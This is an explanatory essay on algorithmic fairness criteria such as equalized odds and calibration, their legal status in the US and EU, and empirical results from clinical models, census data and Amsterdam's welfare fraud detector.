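In the first case, an insurer knows people's driving records and the languages they speak at home. The driving record is related to a person's group only through the outcome. The most accurate score also uses language, because language reveals the group and the groups have different base rates. Equalized odds requires the insurer to use only the driving record. Most people would say this removes profiling.

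In the second case, a lender knows people's incomes. Repayment depends only on income, so the most accurate score uses income alone. But one group is richer, so equalized odds requires the lender to adjust for group, and people with the same income get different scores if they belong to different groups.

Hardt and colleagues give the insurer and the lender the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, so no test based only on those three can distinguish between them. Someone who applies the correction automatically therefore doesn't know whether they are removing group membership from the decision or adding it.

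### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Under equalized odds, a flag means a different risk in group A than in group B, so a lender or judge who saw only flags could use group membership to second-guess the flags. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) partly solve this problem by building new scores that are calibrated in each group and give equal error rates when a decision-maker applies one threshold to everyone.

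The designer keeps the original scores private and gives the decision-maker less detailed ones. Because these are calibrated within groups, the decision-maker has no reason to vary the threshold by group.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from one threshold on calibrated scores exactly when two conditions hold in every group:

- the outcome rate among flagged people is at or above the threshold
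- the outcome rate among unflagged people is below it

The conditions are necessary because calibrated scores match outcome rates. If every flagged person has a score of at least 0.4, then at least 40% of flagged people have the outcome. The conditions are sufficient because the designer can set each person's score to the outcome rate among people in their group who received the same decision, flagged or unflagged.

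Under the rule with equalized odds, the outcome rates are 60% and 49% among flagged people, and 28% and 20% among unflagged people. Any threshold above 28% and no higher than 49% therefore separates the flagged rates from the unflagged rates. Suppose the decision-maker uses 40%, which is right for someone who thinks a false alarm is two-thirds as bad as a miss.

Two scores per group would be enough, but they would discard more information than necessary. Reich and Vijaykumar use an optimisation program to find the most accurate scores that do the job. The program can also leave a margin around the threshold in case the designer doesn't know it exactly. With a margin of 5 points on each side, it would produce these scores:

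| New score | Group A | Group B | Flagged at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 375 people | 94 people | Yes |
| 0.45 | None | 250 people | Yes |
| 0.35 | 333 people | None | No |
| 0.20 | 292 people | 656 people | No |

In A, the designer gives a score of 0.35 to 125 people who used to score 0.6 and 208 who used to score 0.2. In B, the designer gives a score of 0.45 to 156 people who used to score 0.6 and 94 who used to score 0.2. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 0.4 produces a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 56.25% in each.

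### When this is possible

The method depends on the decision-maker's threshold. A court that weighs false positives and false negatives equally would set it at 50%. At that threshold, with the information in the worked example, calibrated scores give equal error rates only if they flag nobody.

A designer can always give everyone their group's base rate as a score. A threshold above both base rates then flags no one, and a threshold below both flags everyone. Both results formally satisfy Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions, so a designer who learns that a solution exists should check that it isn't one of these.

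If the threshold lies between the two groups' base rates, scoring everyone at their group's base rate violates equalized odds, because it flags everyone in A and no one in B. To satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, both groups' ROC curves must then pass above a point that depends only on the threshold and the base rates. At a threshold of 35% in the worked example, that point has a false positive rate of 43% and a true positive rate of 54%. At the same false positive rate, the curves reach true positive rates of 79% in A and 67% in B, so both criteria can be met. More informative inputs raise the curves and make solutions easier to find.

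### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The theorems apply when a single output has to satisfy both sufficiency and separation. Reich and Vijaykumar instead use two outputs, requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues say the theorems are commonly misread as ruling out this combination.

The new scores still violate separation, as the theorems require. The two groups' error rates match only at thresholds above 0.35 and up to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate would be 25% in A and 5% in B, and the true positive rate would be 56% in A and 19% in B. The decisions also still violate predictive parity, since the outcome rates among flagged people remain 60% in A and 49% in B.

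The new scores carry less information about risk. The 125 people in A whose scores fell from 0.6 to 0.35 have the same risk as before, but the decision-maker can no longer see it. The AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.69 in A and from 0.68 to 0.66 in B. The decisions are the same as under the method of Hardt and colleagues, so the 631 errors remain.

The redlining bank described earlier uses the same trick for a different purpose. The people who lose from the mixing may reasonably object that someone made their scores less accurate to balance a statistic. A judge with access to the case files could also notice that some people with a score of 0.35 look much more dangerous than others and treat them accordingly, which would undo the equal error rates.

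Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with a threshold of 54%. They report that it removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

They also simulated a lender who approves only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. They used a national survey with more than 1,800 items per person and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. In this simulation, they required only equal true positive rates.

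| | Approved among good payers, more educated | Approved among good payers, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive inputs | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

In this simulation, adding calibration to the requirement of equal true positive rates cost the lender nothing extra. Both groups also did better than when the lender left out sensitive inputs, a common practice that hurt everyone. But the method refused more good payers in the more educated group than the most accurate score did.

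### What US law allows

In hiring, federal law rules out most of these methods. The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, part of the Civil Rights Act, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This also rules out Reich and Vijaykumar's method, because it moves the different treatment from the cutoff into the score.

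The same section makes employers liable for *disparate impact*, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that applies to everyone. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the rule is job-related and a business necessity, but can still lose if it refuses a suitable alternative with less impact. An employer whose test has this problem can change the test or move the cutoff for everyone, but it can't set a lower cutoff for one group.

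Lenders face a similar ban. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits it. Education isn't on that list, so the ban would not stop a lender from equalising approval rates across education groups, as in Reich and Vijaykumar's simulation. It would, however, bar lenders from using some of the survey's other items.

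For decades, lenders had an exception that came close to a group-specific threshold. They could set up *special purpose credit programs* for people who would probably not qualify under their usual standards, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules on credit discrimination, prohibited or limited targeting by characteristics such as race, sex or religion in these programs, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programs, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

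The new rule also removes much of the pressure to compare outcomes between groups. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the credit discrimination law doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

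These changes don't end disparate-impact law. The Supreme Court has upheld such claims in employment and housing, and the housing law also covers mortgages. Two organisations sued in October 2026 to block the bureau's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

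Courts and prisons must also follow the Constitution. Judges uphold a government's use of race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so separate thresholds for black and white defendants would be very hard to defend. The standard for sex is less strict, and Wisconsin's separate risk tools for women and men survived a challenge.

### What EU law allows

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination has no such general defence.

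A single threshold with unequal error rates would therefore usually raise a question of indirect discrimination, and a lender could try to justify it. Separate thresholds for each ethnic group would probably be direct discrimination against anyone who fails under their own group's threshold but would pass under another group's. The directive lets member states adopt measures to make up for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but it is unclear how far a company could rely on this to defend separate thresholds.

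Accuracy isn't always a legal defence either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums when statistics supported the difference. Insurers therefore can't use sex to set an individual's premium, even when they need it to calibrate prices for both groups.

The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes the tests easier to run but doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination.

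## What happened when equal error rates were enforced

A gap in error rates can close because the worse-off group gains, or because everyone loses and the better-off group loses more. Critics call it *levelling down* when a gap closes only through losses. To tell the two apart, medical researchers often use *net benefit*, which puts both kinds of mistake on one scale:

net benefit = share rightly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t / (1 − t)

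Here t is the risk at which the expected benefit of a flag equals its expected harm. Suppose that everyone flagged in the worked example is treated and that t is 50%, so a needless treatment does as much harm as a useful one does good. The table compares the original rule with the best rule under equalized odds, per 1,000 people in each group.

| | A, original rule | A, equalized odds | B, original rule | B, equalized odds |
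|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly treated | 300 | 225 | 150 | 169 |
| Wrongly treated | 200 | 150 | 100 | 175 |
| Net benefit | 100 | 75 | 50 | −6 |

The true positive rate in group B rises from 50% to 56%, but the extra treatments go to people with a risk of only 20%. Both groups end up worse off, and group B would now do slightly better if the hospital treated nobody in it.

Real data could turn out better than this, since real models are often imperfect in ways that a fairness method might happen to fix.

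### Clinical models trained to make equal errors

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They had records of about 199,000 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million insured patients across the United States and 26,000 intensive care patients in Boston. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

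prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness criterion

A larger λ trades more of the model's accuracy for fairness. The researchers tried ten values of λ for each of six penalties, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race, sex or age).

Without a penalty for violating equalized odds, the readmission model for Stanford had an AUROC of 0.66 for black patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, though its average calibration error was under one percentage point in both groups. As the penalty grew, the models got steadily worse for every group, with few exceptions, and calibration within groups generally worsened too. The gaps in error rates usually narrowed, but because performance fell for the better-off groups rather than improving for the others.

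Sometimes the penalty didn't even reduce the differences it targeted. Among readmitted patients, the heaviest penalty on differences between women and men made those differences larger. By contrast, a penalty for giving groups different scores regardless of outcome (a violation of independence) raised the AUROC for black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Perhaps it stopped the model from fitting chance patterns in a group of only 7,813 people. Pfohl and colleagues accept that penalties may exaggerate how much performance is lost to fairness, compared with methods that impose fairness as a strict constraint.

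A second study, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), measured what such losses would mean for patients. It predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75, to help decide who should take a statin. The study estimated that the drug cuts this risk by 27.5%. If a statin is only just worth taking at a risk of 7.5%, its side effects and inconvenience are as bad as an extra 2.1 percentage points of risk (27.5% of 7.5). For a patient with a 20% risk, the drug lowers the risk by 5.5 points, which leaves a net benefit of 3.4 points after subtracting the harm.

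The researchers tried a separate model for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and methods that focus on the worst-served group. After they adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, none of these gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on data from all groups.

A light penalty for violating equalized odds reduced net benefit only a little and slightly improved the calibration of a model that had overestimated risk. A heavy penalty pulled everyone's predictions towards the average, which brought the groups' error rates closer together but lowered net benefit in every group. Most of this loss came from treating people at the wrong level of risk, so adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without the penalty.

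These results assume that the records are equally accurate for every group and that there is enough treatment for everyone who should have it. The second assumption holds for statins but not for donor kidneys.

### A 2026 study in which black patients gained

Some newer methods try to improve predictions for the worst-served group instead of equalising error rates. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) used data from 418,968 men who had surgery for prostate cancer to compare ordinary training with two alternatives, neither of which enforces equal error rates. One penalises differences between racial groups in average predicted risk. The other focuses training on whichever group the model currently predicts least accurately.

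The ranking figures below are the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly, where each pair has one man from the group and one from outside it. Lower calibration error is better.

| | Ranking: ordinary | Ranking: penalty | Ranking: worst group first | Calibration error: ordinary | Calibration error: penalty | Calibration error: worst group first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
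| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |

Black men gained on both measures and white men lost a little in ranking, so the gap in ranking closed mainly because the worse-off group gained. But the penalty raised calibration error by 27% for Hispanic men and 19% for Asian men, and putting the worst group first raised it by 14% for Asian men. Do and colleagues describe calibration for Asian patients as largely preserved, which seems too favorable.

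All three models also gave poor survival probabilities. Their overall Brier score, the average squared error of those probabilities, was about 0.29, worse than the score of about 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at every date. Improving predictions for one group without hurting others is easier when the starting model is this inaccurate.

### Changing thresholds afterwards works as well as changing the training

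The method of Hardt and colleagues adjusts the decisions for each group after the model is trained, without changing the model. Hundreds of later papers offered more elaborate methods as improvements. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested these claims by training 11,000 models. Hardt co-invented the older method, so he had a stake in the answer, but the code and detailed results are public.

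Their main tests used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income and health insurance. Each task covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people in four racial groups. They trained 1,000 models for each task, using 20 methods. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to the older method because researchers required it to make error rates exactly equal while its rivals only came close, and because the rivals often started from better models.

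To correct the second problem, Cruz and Hardt took each model, including those trained for fairness, and chose the thresholds for each group that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good a model's underlying scores are. They then picked the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to meet every possible limit on the gap in error rates. On every dataset, this matched or beat all the other models at every limit.

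On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Such methods can therefore improve the scores themselves, possibly because they use more computing power. Training a model with one of them took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

Each group starts at the thresholds that are most accurate for it, so adjusting them can't make decisions more accurate for any group. Making error rates exactly equal may require less accurate decisions for every group but one, with some of those decisions made by lottery. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points removes the need for a lottery.

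The same calculation for the worked example shows how the cost rises as the limit tightens:

| Largest gap allowed in either error rate | Fewest errors among 2,000 people |
|---|---|
| 25 points (the original rule) | 550 |
| 20 points | 557 |
| 15 points | 563 |
| 10 points | 577 |
| 5 points | 594 |
| 0 points | 631 |

Removing the first 5 points adds about 7 errors, and removing the last 5 adds about 37. With a limit of 10 points, the best rule flags fewer people in A and changes nothing in B, so if a flag means treatment, nobody in B is better off.

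Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves that the loss of usefulness grows in this way much more generally, including for outcomes with more than two values. Xu measures usefulness by how much information a prediction carries about the outcome, and unfairness by how much it carries about a person's group once the outcome is known. If predictors may use randomness, each further reduction in unfairness of the same size lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. An organisation that tolerates a small gap therefore avoids the part of the correction that would lower usefulness most.

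Xu also identifies a case where some loss can be unavoidable. If the other inputs are related to group only through the outcome, as with the driving records in the insurer example, a predictor that satisfies separation cannot be more useful than the best one that ignores group. Xu used the measure of unfairness as a training penalty and reports that this method often beats other training methods when little unfairness is allowed. Cruz and Hardt's result still gives developers a reason to try adjusting thresholds first.

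But that requires knowing each person's group when making the decision. Hospitals don't always have this information, as Do and colleagues point out, and employers and lenders often can't legally use it. This is why methods that use group membership only during training remain useful.

### Fairness at one hospital often didn't carry over to others

Models can often infer a patient's race, sex or age from images, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They compared how often the models missed illness in each group, because a missed illness can delay treatment. For an enlarged heart, the miss rates of ordinary models differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some other gaps between age groups reached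 30 points.

Several methods closed such gaps while keeping AUROC about the same, both overall and in the worst-served group. This is better than the result of the 2020 experiments, since closing the gaps didn't require worse rankings. But among models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. They also had lower average precision, a measure of how reliable their positive results were.

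The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that ranked patients well in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak.

One model, trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared sick women and men equally often on X-rays from Stanford. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. Tests on the Stanford X-rays would not have revealed this gap.

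Choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Yang and colleagues also recommend monitoring each group's results after deployment. The gains in the prostate cancer study need the same check, because the researchers trained and tested those models on a single registry.

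### The levelling-down objection and how to level up

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that results like these follow from how the field defines fairness. If a criterion requires only that two groups get the same results, harming the better-off group satisfies it just as helping the worse-off group does. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and say it defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged people. They don't rule out levelling down, but they find that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it.

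The clinical experiments with equalized odds support this objection. The objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places, because someone in group B gains each place that group A loses, although the total benefit may still fall.

But defenders of equal error rates point out that a gap can also prompt an organisation to collect better data. Suppose the hospital in the worked example runs a new test on the 750 people in B who score 0.2, and learns that 125 of them have a risk of 60% and the other 625 a risk of 12%. If it also treats those 125, the true positive rate in B rises from 50% to 75%, the same as in A, and net benefit in B rises from 50 to 75 without making anyone in A worse off.

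The false positive rates would still differ (33.3% in A and 21.4% in B), so the decisions would fail equalized odds. To pass the test, a hospital would have to undo some of this improvement.

Changing what happens to flagged people can also help. If a court reminded them of their court dates instead of jailing them, the error rates would stay the same, but a false positive would do very little harm.

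*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) turns this idea into a standard, which is to compare each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced and to raise the lowest. Developers can do this by using the best available model for each group, which also raises the overall benefit. When places are scarce, they may have to give up some overall benefit to help the worst-served group. By this standard, the new test in B is an improvement, and equalized odds fails because it lowers B's net benefit from 50 to −6.

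### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam tried to equalise one kind of error in a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and it took far more care than most governments do. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging an application could harm the applicant.

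Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the city's documents and on tests the city ran for the reporters. The city's model used 15 inputs, none of which was sex, race or nationality, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations and admitted that caseworkers' judgements about what deserved investigation were partly subjective.

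The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

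The city chose to equalise the third row, which it called the "false positive share". Equalising it spreads needless investigations evenly across whole groups, but does not equalise the false positive rate, which is in the last row. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would have been about 26% and 35%.

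The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight past cases had in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The two groups then had almost the same false positive share. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

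The first of these side effects was not mathematically guaranteed, although Lighthouse Reports says it was. The theorems only rule out closing all the gaps at once, and a more accurate model could have narrowed both. Reweighting can have other unexpected effects. In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) built a tool that gives more weight to errors on disadvantaged groups. When they set it to equalise how often people of different ages were predicted to earn over $50,000, its predictions moved towards equalized odds instead.

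From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, so Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly went up, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

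The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Raising the threshold could have reduced wrong flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Yang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in X-rays. The city had completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so it couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications.

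In late November 2023, Amsterdam announced that it was shelving the system. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the biases that remained in the pilot, including bias against women. The city had corrected only for nationality.
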